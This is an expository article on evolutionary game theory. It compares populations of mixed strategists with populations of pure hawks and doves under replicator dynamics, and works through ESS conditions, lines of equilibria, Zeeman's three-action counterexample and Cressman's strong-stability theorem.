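# Mixed strategies and populations of pure strategists: when they are equivalent under replicator dynamics, and how noise separates them

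## What is the difference between an individual that mixes and a population that is mixed?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread when the reproductive success of each one depends on how common the others are. The animals need not reason, because a heritable behaviour becomes more common whenever the animals that show it leave more offspring than average. In many of these games selection ends in a mixture, with some contests fought hard and others not. This mixture can arise in two ways. Each animal may vary what it does, or each may do the same thing all its life while some of its neighbours do something else. Counting the actions alone would not distinguish the two cases.

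### The Hawk-Dove game

The usual example is a contest between two animals of one species over a resource, say a patch of territory, worth V in extra offspring. Each animal takes one of two actions. Hawk means fighting for the resource; dove means giving way to a hawk and sharing with another dove. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, and the dove leaves with nothing but unhurt. Two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks fight, and on average each gains half the resource and bears half the cost of the fight, C, which comes to (V − C)/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

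| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Because C is larger than V, the better action is always the opposite of the opponent's, so neither action can take over completely. If C were smaller than V, hawk would be the better action against either opponent and doves would disappear.

Suppose that opponents play hawk in a share x of contests. On average, an animal playing hawk then earns −1 · x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x, and an animal playing dove earns 1 − x. The gap between them is 1 − 2x, or (V − Cx)/2 in general. It is positive when hawks are rare, negative when they are common, and zero at x = V/C = 1/2. This is the equilibrium mix, p*, the action frequencies at which all actions in use earn the same payoff. Here both actions earn 1/2. Everyone would earn 1 in a population of doves, but a single hawk in it would earn 2, so such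 a population would not last.

### Two populations with the same behaviour

The calculation determines how often animals play hawk, but not which animals play it. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, describe two populations consistent with the result. In one, every animal has the same inherited type and plays hawk with probability one half. This population is monomorphic, and its members are mixed strategists. In the other, half the animals always play hawk and half always play dove. This population is polymorphic because it contains two inherited types, and its members are pure strategists. A population can also combine mixed and pure strategists. If 40 per cent are mixed strategists, 30 per cent always play hawk and 30 per cent always play dove, animals still play hawk half the time.

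If the population is large and animals meet at random, a quarter of contests in each of these cases are between two hawks, a quarter are between two doves, and half are between a hawk and a dove. The average payoff is always 1/2. A field worker could tell the populations apart only by following individual animals from one contest to the next.

Martins and Vicente (2007), in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, point out that a gene can produce a mixed strategy in two ways. Each carrier may randomise at every contest, or a fixed proportion of carriers may behave one way for life and the rest the other way, as if each had tossed a coin at birth. In the second case, even an observer who followed individual animals would see lifelong hawks and lifelong doves, just as among pure strategists. The difference would show up only in their offspring. Pure hawks that reproduce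 asexually have only hawks as offspring, whereas a hawk whose behaviour was set by a fair coin toss at birth has hawks and doves in equal numbers.

Both routes count as mixing for the spread of the gene, because a gene's growth depends on the average payoff over all its carriers. If there are many carriers, they play hawk in half their contests by either route. If an animal fights only once in its life, the two routes are identical. The term mixed strategist therefore covers any animal whose inherited type plays each action with a fixed probability, by either route.

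Something like the coin toss at birth may exist in nature. Kain et al. (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, observed that individual fruit flies differ strikingly in the light and temperature they prefer. They used real weather and climate data to simulate the survival and reproduction of flies with different temperature preferences. They found that the variation could be a form of bet-hedging, in which one genotype produces varied individuals so that some survive whatever the conditions. The flies illustrate the coin toss but not a game between individuals, because their preferences concern the weather rather than rivals. Kain et al. also call the evidence for bet-hedging scarce.

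### Stable strategies and stable states

The central concept of the field is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced it as a strategy that, once most of a population has adopted it, leaves no mutant strategy able to achieve higher reproductive fitness. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of two conditions holds:

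1. E(I, I) > E(J, I): the mutant does worse against the residents than the residents do against each other.
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J): the mutant does equally well against the residents, but the residents do better against the mutant than it does against itself.

Maynard Smith and Price added the second condition because of genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs even without selection. If a mutant ties with the residents, selection does not act against it while it is rare, so its numbers may drift upwards until mutants meet one another often. Its payoff against other mutants then affects whether it keeps spreading.

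In the Hawk-Dove game, the second condition determines whether the mixed strategist is an ESS, because every mutant ties on the first. Against a mixed strategist who plays hawk half the time, a hawk earns (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2, a dove earns (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and any randomiser in between earns the same. The mixed strategist is an ESS because it earns −1/2 against a hawk, where a second hawk would earn −1, and 3/2 against a dove, where a second dove would earn 1. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, it earns 2(1/2 − q)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This advantage is positive for every q other than one half, but shrinks very fast as q approaches one half. Neither pure action is an ESS, since a dove does better than the residents in a population of hawks, as does a hawk in a population of doves.

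The half-and-half population of pure strategists is stable, even though no animal in it plays an ESS. Suppose a hard winter kills more hawks than doves and leaves the hawks at 40 per cent. Hawks then earn 0.8 on average and doves 0.6, so the hawks' share climbs back towards a half. The encyclopedia article *Evolutionarily stable strategy* gives Maynard Smith's 1982 definitions of both an ESS and an evolutionarily stable state. A population is in an evolutionarily stable state if selection restores its genetic composition after a disturbance that is not too large. The term describes the composition of a whole population, which may be monomorphic or polymorphic, whereas an ESS is a strategy that an individual plays.

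People confuse a mixing individual with a mixed population partly because the abbreviation ESS is used for both. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) expand it as "evolutionarily stable strategy" in their introduction and as "evolutionarily stable state" in their formal definition, and credit Maynard Smith and Price with both. The numbers also agree in the Hawk-Dove game, where the stable strategy is to play hawk with probability V/C and the stable state of the pure types is a share V/C of hawks. Taylor and Jonker observed that with only two pure strategies, a mixture passes the ESS test exactly when selection restores it after a disturbance. They found a counterexample with three, so this equivalence does not hold in general.

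### The replicator equation

Neither definition says how fast a population changes, or by what path. For that, theorists use the replicator equation. Let x be the share of hawks in a population of hawks and doves, and let f_H and f_D be the average payoffs of the two types. Then

dx/dt = x (f_H − φ), where φ = x f_H + (1 − x) f_D.

The left side is the rate at which the hawks' share changes. On the right, φ is the average payoff in the whole population, so the bracket measures how much better or worse than average the hawks do. The bracket is multiplied by x because twice as many hawks, at the same payoff, add twice as many young. Dividing both sides by x shows that the proportional growth rate of a type's share equals its payoff minus the population average.

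At x = 0.7, for example, hawks earn −0.1 and doves 0.3, and the average is 0.02. The hawks' share shrinks at a rate of 0.12 and the doves' share grows at a rate of 0.28. Writing out φ in full turns the equation into

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_H − f_D) = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The population can rest at x = 0, x = 1/2 or x = 1. It rests at 0 and 1 only because one type is missing, and a few immigrants of that type would set it moving. From any mix in between, it goes to x = 1/2 and stays there.

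Taylor and Jonker derived the equation by assuming that each individual uses one pure strategy throughout its life, that its offspring use the same one, and that a strategy's payoff is the growth rate of the number of individuals using it. A strategy's share of the population then grows at that rate minus the population's average rate. Only differences in payoff affect the shares, so a payoff of −1 is not a problem. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, shows that the same equation describes people who copy others in proportion to how much better the others are doing. Births, deaths and imitation are random, and the equation tracks their expected effect. Sandholm also shows that this approximation is close over a limited time if the population is large, but is not guaranteed to stay close over an unlimited time.

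Hauert (2004) notes in *Well-mixed populations* that the x in the equation can also stand for an individual's propensity to choose an action, instead of a share of the population, without changing the calculations or conclusions. Suppose that everyone plays hawk with probability p and a rare mutant does so with probability q. By Hauert's argument, the mutant can invade when (q − p)(1 − 2p) is positive. Slightly more hawkish mutants can therefore invade when p is below one half, and slightly more dovish ones can invade when it is above one half, so a series of small replacements brings the propensity to one half. A population of hawks and doves reaches the same mix by changing their proportions, which requires only births and deaths, whereas changing the propensity also requires a supply of new mutants.

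### From Nash's thesis to the biologists

The idea that a mixed strategy might describe a population is older than its use in biology. In the game theory of the 1940s and 1950s, a mixed strategy meant that a rational player deliberately randomised to be unpredictable. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, recount that Nash's doctoral thesis of 1950 contained another interpretation, which he called "mass-action". Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, with players drawn at random from these populations. The players need not understand the game or reason in complex ways. They only learn from experience which pure strategies work best, and come to use those. The frequencies of the pure strategies therefore form an equilibrium whose probabilities are "the average behavior in each of the populations",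 and no single player has to randomise.

Scholars disagree about how much of evolutionary game theory is already in Nash's mass-action passage. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population “Mass-Action” and Evolutionary Stability*, remark that Nash was not explicit about any selection process that would lead a population to equilibrium, and they show that some equilibria have no mass-action counterpart in finite populations. The passage had little influence in any case. Selten and Hammerstein, in their contribution to the Nobel seminar, describe it as buried in an unpublished dissertation and missing from the textbooks. Biologists arrived at the population view independently, and Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know that their ESS was related to Nash's equilibrium.

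Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper compares five strategies for a contest of many moves: Hawk, Bully, Retaliator, Prober-Retaliator and a peaceable one named Mouse. None is called Dove, although the paper is often cited as the source of the Hawk-Dove game, for instance in the review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. Mixing enters only in the second half, which considers animals that cannot injure each other, so the one that persists longer wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a mutant that holds out slightly longer than everyone else does better. A particular spread of limits is stable, with low ones common and high ones rare. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a stable population either is genetically polymorphic, with its members' limits spread in this way, or consists of individuals whose behaviour varies from contest to contest in the same proportions.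 They gave no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Taylor and Jonker also left the choice open, although they derived their equation for animals that never change their strategy. They explained that the state of the population could equally be the overall proportion of times that mixing players use each action, and that the better interpretation depends on the game. They wrote, "In our mathematical treatment we do not distinguish between the two interpretations". Nearly thirty years later, Martins and Vicente reported a general assumption that the choice makes no difference, and Nunn and colleagues find that most work on replicator equations has neglected the choice.

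Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, disagreed with that assumption. They described the alternatives as a complex population of simple individuals and a simple population of complex ones, and argued that natural selection distinguishes between them in subtle ways. Whether they were right depends on whether selection favours either kind of animal when mixed strategists live alongside pure hawks and doves in a population that already plays hawk half the time.

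## Why does the replicator equation treat the two populations as the same?

Selection can favour mixed strategists over hawks and doves, or the reverse, only if the types earn different amounts when they live together. So put all three in one population, with shares h, d and m that add up to 1, and let the mixed strategists play hawk half the time. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the type on the left are:

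| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a mixed strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mixed strategist | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Each entry in the bottom row is the average of the two above it, because a mixed strategist plays hawk in half its contests and dove in the other half. For the same reason, each entry in the last column is the average of the two to its left.

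### The equation for three types

A random opponent plays hawk with probability x = h + m/2. Hawks therefore earn 2 − 3x and doves 1 − x, just as they did without mixed strategists, and mixed strategists earn the average of the two, 3/2 − 2x. The three shares affect these payoffs only through x, because a hawk in a fight is harmed equally whether its opponent always fights or only sometimes does.

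Let a prime stand for a rate of change. With φ again the population's average payoff, the replicator equation for the three types is

h′ = h(f_H − φ), d′ = d(f_D − φ), m′ = m(f_M − φ).

The hawks' advantage over the doves, f_H − f_D, is 1 − 2x. Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same number as d − h, so hawks do better than doves whenever there are fewer of them. Putting the payoffs into the equation gives

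h′ = h(1 − x)(d − h)

d′ = −d x(d − h)

m′ = ½ m(d − h)².

In a population with 20 per cent hawks, 40 per cent doves and 40 per cent mixed strategists, average play is x = 0.4. Hawks earn 0.8, doves 0.6 and mixed strategists 0.7, and the average payoff is 0.68. The hawks' share therefore grows at a rate of 0.024, the mixed strategists' share grows at a rate of 0.008, and the doves' share shrinks at a rate of 0.032.

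### The line of equilibria

All three rates contain the factor d − h, so they are all zero when hawks and doves are equally common, whatever the share of mixed strategists. The population is therefore at rest at any composition with h = d = (1 − m)/2. These compositions range from half hawks and half doves to all mixed strategists, and include the earlier blend of 40 per cent mixed strategists and 30 per cent of each pure type.

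The possible populations can be pictured as a triangle, where each corner is a population of one type and each point inside is a blend of the three. The resting points are the all-hawk corner, the all-dove corner, and a straight line from the midpoint of the hawk–dove side to the mixed corner. Martins and Vicente found such a line in every two-action game where both actions coexist at equilibrium. If p* is not one half, the ratio of hawks to doves along the line is p* to 1 − p*.

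Nunn and colleagues allow the three types to have any probabilities of playing hawk, not only those of pure hawks, pure doves and perfect randomisers. They find that the population rests wherever the average probability, weighted by the types' shares, equals V/C. If V/C is 0.5 and the types play hawk with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the line of resting points runs from an equal split between the first and last types to a population with two-thirds of the middle type and one-third of the last.

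A population with several types can have the same average play as one in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy. *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (2017) gives an example of a group of crabs that play one of two actions, Small and Large. A quarter always play Small, a quarter play it one time in six, and half play it three times in four. The group as a whole plays Small two-thirds of the time, as it would if every crab randomised with that probability. With four types and two actions, the compositions that share an average form a flat sheet instead of a line.

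Such lines and sheets are rare in replicator equations. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, cites Zeeman's result that for almost all payoff tables the equation has at most one resting point at which every type is present. The table above is an exception because its third row is an exact average of the first two. If randomising lowered a mixed strategist's payoff by even 0.01 per contest, the row would no longer be that average and the line would disappear.

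### Which disturbances does selection correct?

To find out what happens near the line, let u = h − d be the imbalance between the pure types. Average play is off by half as much, since x − 1/2 = u/2. Subtracting d′ from h′ gives

u′ = −u[h(1 − x) + d x].

Close to the line, x is almost one half, so the bracket is almost (h + d)/2, which equals (1 − m)/2. The imbalance therefore shrinks at a proportional rate of (1 − m)/2, which is also the hawks' share at the nearby resting point. Meanwhile, m′ = ½ m u², which is less than 0.00005 when u is 0.01.

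Linearising means keeping only the terms proportional to a small disturbance and dropping those with its square or higher powers. It describes the behaviour near a resting point by a few directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. A disturbance in a given direction shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. In the Hawk-Dove game, the eigenvalue is −h for a disturbance that swaps hawks for doves. It is zero for a disturbance along the line, which swaps mixed strategists for hawks and doves in equal numbers. In general, linearising can't settle what happens when an eigenvalue is zero, because the outcome may depend on the dropped terms. Here, a population displaced exactly along the line is at another resting point and stays there. The dropped terms matter only when the population is off the line, where they give the mixed strategists a slight gain.

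The earlier example had 40 per cent mixed strategists and 30 per cent of each pure type. If accidents change the pure shares to 28 per cent hawks and 32 per cent doves, hawks earn 0.56 and doves 0.52, so the imbalance shrinks. If accidents instead raise the mixed strategists to 50 per cent and leave 25 per cent of each pure type, everyone still earns 1/2, so selection neither restores the old composition nor moves the population further from it.

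*Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems* (Sigmund, 1987) shows that the population always changes in the direction that increases a certain function fastest, provided that distances between compositions give extra weight to changes in rare types. For the Hawk-Dove game with these payoffs, the function is 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². It depends only on average play, x, so it is at its maximum everywhere on the line of equilibria. A population of only hawks and doves follows the same function, but only one composition maximizes it.

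Where on the line a population comes to rest depends on where it started. Let h, d and m be the shares of hawks, doves and mixed strategists. A mixed strategist's growth rate is always midway between those of hawks and doves, so hd grows at the same proportional rate as m², and the ratio hd/m² never changes. In the population with 20 per cent hawks, 40 per cent doves and 40 per cent mixed strategists, this ratio is 0.5. That population comes to rest at the only point on the line with the same ratio, where there are about 29.3 per cent of each pure type and 41.4 per cent mixed strategists. A population that started with the same average play but fewer mixed strategists would end with fewer of them.

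### Payoffs along a straight line

The neutrality comes from the way payoffs add up. An animal that plays hawk with probability q earns

q f_H + (1 − q) f_D.

The payoff is a straight line when plotted against q. It slopes upwards when hawk is the better action and downwards when dove is. At p* the two actions have the same payoff, so the line is flat and every q does equally well. This might not hold if the payoff were curved. For instance, if two fights in a row did more than twice the harm of one, an animal that spread its fights out could do better than one that always fought.

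Sigmund separates two easily confused assumptions. The first is that an animal's payoff is linear in its own probability. The second is that the payoff to each action depends on the population only through average play, possibly nonlinearly. Sigmund reports that Thomas (1984) called games that satisfy the second assumption "degenerating", because their payoffs don't depend on the full composition of the population.

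The sex ratio is an example in which the second dependence does curve. A mother that produces sons and daughters plays a mixed strategy, and the number of her grandchildren measures how well it does. Every grandchild has one father and one mother. If sons make up a share s of the next generation, each son therefore has offspring in proportion to 1/s and each daughter in proportion to 1/(1 − s). A mother whose sons are a fraction p of her brood scores

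p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s).

When the fraction of sons in the generation, s, is 0.4, a son is worth 1/s = 2.5 and a daughter 1/(1 − s) ≈ 1.67, so mothers that produce more sons do better. At s = 1/2 both are worth 2, so every mother scores 2 whatever her own ratio. Although these payoffs are not linear in s, every population with an average of s = 1/2 is again at rest. All mothers may produce equal numbers of each sex, or half may produce only sons and the other half only daughters.

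Sigmund concludes that the theory predicts the ratio in the whole population, not the ratios of individuals. The theory therefore does not explain why individual ratios near one half are so common in real populations. Orzack, Hines and Gomulkiewicz (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, observe that biologists widely read ESS models as predictions about individuals, although some models with a mixed ESS predict only the population's overall mixture.

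### The Bishop-Cannings theorem

Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that a tie between actions accompanies every mixed ESS, in any game with a payoff table. Let I be a mixed strategy that is an ESS, and consider the actions that I plays with a probability above zero. The theorem states that each of them earns the same against I as I earns against itself:

E(i, I) = E(I, I) for every action i that I uses.

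No action can earn more than E(I, I) against I, because a mutant that always played it would beat the residents. E(I, I) is the weighted average of what the actions in use earn, so if none of them earns more, none can earn less, and they all earn E(I, I). A lemma in *MA3662 Lecture 16*, a university lecture on game theory, extends this to other mixed strategies, which do as well against I as I does if and only if they use only actions that earn E(I, I) against I.

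*Evolutionary games on graphs* also gives the second part of the theorem, which is that if a game has two different ESSs, the set of actions that one uses cannot contain the set that the other uses. A mixed ESS that uses every action is therefore the only ESS in the game. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls this second part the Bishop–Cannings theorem, so readers may see either part under that name.

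In the Hawk-Dove game, the first part implies that hawk and dove tie at 1/2 against mixed strategists. They also tie in a polymorphic population with average play p*, because a newcomer there faces hawk and dove play in the same proportions. The second part confirms that neither pure hawk nor pure dove is an ESS, because each uses only one of the two actions in the mixed ESS.

However, a mix can be unstable even when both actions earn the same. Suppose drivers choose between left and right, and do better when more of the others choose the same side. When half choose each side, both choices earn the same, but any small majority grows. This game also has a line of compositions at which the population rests, but the population moves away from it once either side has a majority. In the Hawk-Dove game, the population returns to its line because the rarer action earns more.

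### How fast average play returns

Populations along the line rest at the same average play, but they do not return to it equally fast. With two actions, the speed follows from the straight-line payoff. A type's payoff is f_D + q(f_H − f_D), so the types with higher q grow faster when hawk is the better action. Average play is the average of q over the population, and adding up the contributions of all the types gives the formula that Sigmund derives:

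dx/dt = (f_H − f_D) Var(q).

Var(q) is the variance of q among individuals, the average squared distance from the mean. The first factor depends only on x and sets the direction in which average play moves, while the variance affects only the speed. If everyone is a pure strategist, the variance is x(1 − x), and the formula becomes the replicator equation for hawks and doves.

Suppose average play is 0.7, so that dove is the better action. In a population of pure hawks and doves, the variance is 0.21 and average play falls at a rate of 0.084. If half the animals play hawk with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.8, the variance is 0.01 and average play falls 21 times more slowly, at 0.004. It also never falls below 0.6, because no animal plays hawk less often than that. If every animal plays hawk with probability 0.7, average play does not change until a mutant or an immigrant arrives,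 even though all the animals would earn more by fighting less.

On the line of equilibria, the variance is (1 − m)/4. The table shows how the variance affects recovery from a small imbalance. In one unit of time, a type with a growth rate of 1 would multiply its numbers by about 2.7.

| Share of mixed strategists | Variance of q | Eigenvalue | Time for the imbalance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
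| 40% | 0.15 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.025 | −0.05 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.0025 | −0.005 | 139 |

When mixed strategists make up 100 per cent of the population, the eigenvalue reaches zero and recovery is no longer exponential. If a few hawks enter such a population, with no doves, their share h falls at a rate of about h²/2. Hawks that start at 2 per cent take about 100 units of time to fall to 1 per cent, and another 200 to fall to half a per cent.

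Mixed strategists slow a population's return to p*, but they also reduce how far it moves from p* when a disturbance falls on the pure types, so the population does not necessarily spend more time far from p*. In a population of pure hawks and doves, a winter that kills a third of the hawks moves the average probability of playing hawk from 0.5 to 0.4. If 90 per cent of the animals are mixed strategists, the same winter moves it only to about 0.49.

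Hines derived the corresponding equation for any number of actions in 1980. Let x now be the list of action frequencies in the population, and A the payoff table, so that A x lists what each action earns. Then

dx/dt = Cov · A x.

Cov is the covariance matrix of the strategies in the population. Its diagonal entries are the variances among individuals in how often they play each action, and its other entries measure how the probabilities of two actions vary together. With only hawk and dove, an animal that plays more hawk plays less dove, so the equation reduces to the payoff gap times the variance. Akin notes in *Exponential Families and Game Dynamics* that for a population of pure strategists the diagonal entries are x_i(1 − x_i) and the others are −x_i x_j. Putting these into Hines's equation gives the ordinary replicator equation, which is therefore the special case in which nobody mixes.

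### States and strategies

Hines's equation is incomplete because selection also changes the covariance, in a way that depends on finer details of how strategies vary. According to Akin, Zeeman (1981) avoided this difficulty by taking the whole distribution of strategies as the state of the population. In the Hawk-Dove game, the state is then the number of animals at each value of q from 0 to 1, and each number grows at a rate equal to the payoff at that value minus the population average. The strategy the population appears to play is only the mean of this distribution, and many different states have the same mean.

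Akin proved that the process is much simpler than a distribution with infinitely many values would suggest. In the Hawk-Dove case, selection can only tilt the starting distribution. It multiplies the number of animals at each q by e^(kq), where k changes over time but is the same for every q, and then rescales the total to 1. The starting distribution and the path of average play therefore determine the whole state at any moment. The ratio hd/m² stays constant because a tilt multiplies hd and m² by the same factor.

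Akin also proved that if a mix is a rest point of the pure-strategist equation, every population with that average is also at rest, whatever strategies its members play. The converse holds only if the strategies present are varied enough. For example, a population in which everyone plays hawk with probability 0.7 is at rest, but a population of 70% hawks and 30% doves is not.

What counts as stable changes when we consider population states rather than strategies. Among pure strategists alone, half hawks and half doves is an evolutionarily stable state. It stops being one once mixed strategists can appear, because selection does not remove the first few. An all-mixed population is not an evolutionarily stable state either. The mixed strategy is an ESS, so selection opposes hawks or doves when either type arrives without the other, but not when both arrive together in equal numbers. The definition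 of an ESS does not cover this case because it concerns one mutant strategy at a time.

Selection returns the population to the line, but not to any particular point on it. For such cases, Thomas (1985) used the idea of an evolutionarily stable set, which is a collection of states with this property. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends this extension for games with singular payoff matrices, in which one row is a combination of others. The payoff matrix for hawks, doves and mixed strategists is singular.

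If the average strategy is an ESS, whether average play returns to it after a disturbance does not depend on which strategies make up the population. Akin proved that selection brings average play back to an ESS from any starting distribution with enough variety, and Hines had reached a similar result through the covariance equation. Hines also argued the converse, that a mix must be an ESS if it is stable whatever the covariance. A correction published as a *Letter to the editor* leaves the stability result intact but weakens the converse. With two actions, a change in covariance affects only how fast average play returns to p*, but with three or more it can also change the direction in which average play moves.

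## Can the equivalence fail without any noise?

With two actions, if selection restores a mix of pure strategists after a small disturbance, the same mix is always an ESS when an individual plays it. An action's overall frequency can only rise or fall, so stability and the ESS condition both require that the action that has become too rare earns more than the other.

With three actions, average play can also move around an equilibrium, leaving it in one direction and returning from another, so a stable mix of pure strategists need not be an ESS.

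### Zeeman's game

In 1980 Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, gave an example with these payoffs:

| | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Action 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Action 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If opponents use the three actions equally often, each action earns 2/3. The equilibrium mix is therefore x* = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

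Suppose first that everyone is a pure strategist, with a third of the population playing each action. The eigenvalues at this equilibrium are (−1 ± i√2)/3. The real part, −1/3, is negative, so small disturbances die out. The imaginary part means the population circles the equilibrium as it returns. A full turn takes about 13 units of time, during which the disturbance shrinks to roughly 1 per cent of its original size.

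The population first moves further away before it returns. If action 1 gains one percentage point at the expense of action 3, its excess grows to about 2.4 points before it shrinks. Action 1 does best against action 2, but because action 2 does worst against action 1, it becomes rarer as action 1 spreads. Action 3 then spreads, which hurts action 1 and helps action 2, and the population spirals inwards.

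Suppose that everyone plays x*, and a mutant appears that plays y = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Against x* it earns 2/3, as every strategy does. Against y, the three actions earn 4/3, −2/3 and 1/2, so the mutant earns 0.528 and the residents earn 0.389. The mutant therefore ties with x* on the first ESS condition and beats it on the second. Its advantage is small while it rarely meets other mutants, so it takes about 365 units of time to grow from 1 to 2 per cent of the population. But the advantage is always positive, so if no other type appears, the mutant replaces the residents completely.

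The two populations have the same average play and the same payoffs, but selection restores only one of them after a small disturbance. Nothing random happens after the mutant arrives.

Some mutants do fail. If a mutant plays action 1 with probability 1/3 + a and action 2 with probability 1/3 + b, it earns

5a² − 8b²

more against itself than the residents earn against it. The corresponding quantity in the Hawk-Dove game, −2(1/2 − q)², is negative for every mutant. Here the sign depends on how the mutant differs from the residents. Mutants that mainly change how often they play action 2 die out, while mutants that mainly exchange actions 1 and 3 can invade.

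Zeeman used the mutant that always plays action 1. It earns 0 against itself, while x* earns −4/3 against it, so it takes over a population of x* players. Everyone then earns 0 instead of 2/3. The new population still resists invasion, because actions 2 and 3 earn −3 and −1 against action 1, so always playing action 1 is an ESS. By the Bishop–Cannings theorem, this alone rules out x* as an ESS, since x* also uses action 1.

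The rival ESS also prevents the even mix from attracting every population of pure strategists in which all the actions are present. If action 1 is common enough at the start, the population goes to all action 1 instead. Zeeman proved that an ESS that uses every action attracts all such populations.

### Why mixed strategists can do what a group cannot

Taylor and Jonker had already found a stable mix that was not an ESS, and they tried to explain why the two tests gave different results. In their example, a small group joins a population of pure strategists at equilibrium. Of every 35 newcomers, 18 play action 1 and 17 play action 2. The newcomers do better than the residents on average, but those playing action 2 do much better than those playing action 1. The newcomers' offspring therefore include too many action 2 players to preserve the combination that gave the group its advantage, and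 the population circles back to equilibrium.

The group could keep its advantage only by moving offspring from its action 2 players to its action 1 players, so that the ratio stayed at 18 to 17. Taylor and Jonker thought that such concerted action would require a new kind of game theory. A mixed strategist keeps its ratio fixed without any cooperation between individuals. The payoffs from all its actions together determine how many offspring it has, and those offspring all inherit the same probabilities, so the ratio stays the same even when one action earns more.

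The disagreement occurs across a range of payoffs. Taylor and Jonker varied one payoff and found that the equilibrium is an ESS when that payoff is below 0, but that a population of pure strategists remains stable there for values up to 3. Zeeman showed that small changes to the payoffs in his game do not change its overall behaviour.

A biologist who looked only for ESSs in Zeeman's game would find the population where everyone plays action 1 and miss the stable mixture. Some games have a stable mixture but no ESS at all. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) describes one with four actions arranged in a circle, where each earns 1 against the next and 0 against the rest. Pure strategists settle at a quarter each, but an individual who plays all four actions equally often is not an ESS. A mutant that plays action 1 half the time and actions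 2 and 4 a quarter of the time each does exactly as well against either type, so selection neither removes nor favours it.

The same difficulty arises for populations that never settle. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (2026) extends the ESS condition to populations that cycle, and gives examples of stable cycles that do not satisfy the extended condition.

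### Strong stability

A test that works for pure strategists may therefore give the wrong answer once mixed strategists can appear. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states a theorem of Cressman's that gives the right test. Suppose a set of inherited types, pure or mixed, can be combined so that their average play is p*. If, for every such set, average play returns to p* after starting close to it with all the types present, p* is strongly stable. By the theorem, a strategy is strongly stable exactly when it is an ESS.

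One direction follows almost directly from the definition of an ESS. If p* is not an ESS, selection fails to eliminate some mutant from a population of p* players. In a population of just those two types, average play does not return to p*.

For the other direction, suppose that p* is an ESS that uses every action. Choose weights w_k for the types so that their strategies, weighted in this way, average to p*. Let s_k be the share of type k, and let p be the population's average play. The replicator equation gives

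d/dt Σ w_k log s_k = E(p*, p) − E(p, p).

The right side is what a p* player would earn in this population, minus what the average member earns. For an ESS of this kind, it is positive whenever p differs from p*. The sum on the left therefore keeps rising until average play reaches p*. The argument requires only that some blend of the types' strategies gives p*. If p* gives some actions zero probability, the same reasoning applies close to p*.

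In Zeeman's game the right side is 8b² − 5a², where a and b now measure how far average play is from x*. This is positive in some directions and negative in others, so the sum can rise or fall. A population of pure strategists still returns to x* because of how it circles that point, but populations made up of other types might not.

By the covariance equation, small disturbances of average play die out in this game if 5a² − 8b², averaged over all the animals, is negative. They grow if it is positive, provided that the types differ in more than one direction. The values for the three pure types are 4/3, −3 and −1/3, which average −2/3. Mixed strategists that play x* exactly contribute 0, so adding them makes disturbances die out more slowly but doesn't make them grow.

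The population can also include equal numbers of two other mixed types, y = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its mirror image (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Each contributes 5/36. If they make up more than about 83 per cent of the population, with the rest split evenly among the pure types, the average becomes positive and average play is no longer stable. Below that level the population can rest with any share of them, because every type earns 2/3 and so selection does not hold their share down.

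If p* is an ESS, this cannot happen, because every mutant makes a negative contribution. The ESS condition is the right test when any mixed type might arise. If heredity allows only pure types, the ESS condition is too strict, and the right test is Taylor and Jonker's, which checks whether a population of pure strategists returns to equilibrium. The payoff table does not specify which types can arise, so it is not enough to choose between the tests.

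### When the mixed population is the stable one

The theorem assumes that the population changes continuously and that payoffs are linear. Without these assumptions, a strategy can be an ESS while the matching population of pure strategists is unstable.

The equivalence can fail without noise when generations are discrete. Taylor and Jonker considered a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and both players lose a little in a tie. The even mix is an ESS, and in continuous time a population of pure strategists spirals towards it. If all animals instead reproduce at once, in proportion to one plus their payoff, the population overshoots because each generation responds to the frequencies at its start, which have changed by its end. When each player loses 0.1 in a tie, small deviations grow by about 14 per cent per generation. In a population where everyone randomises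 evenly, a single rare mutant type still declines. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, a small imbalance between pure hawks and pure doves shrinks by about a third each generation under the same rule.

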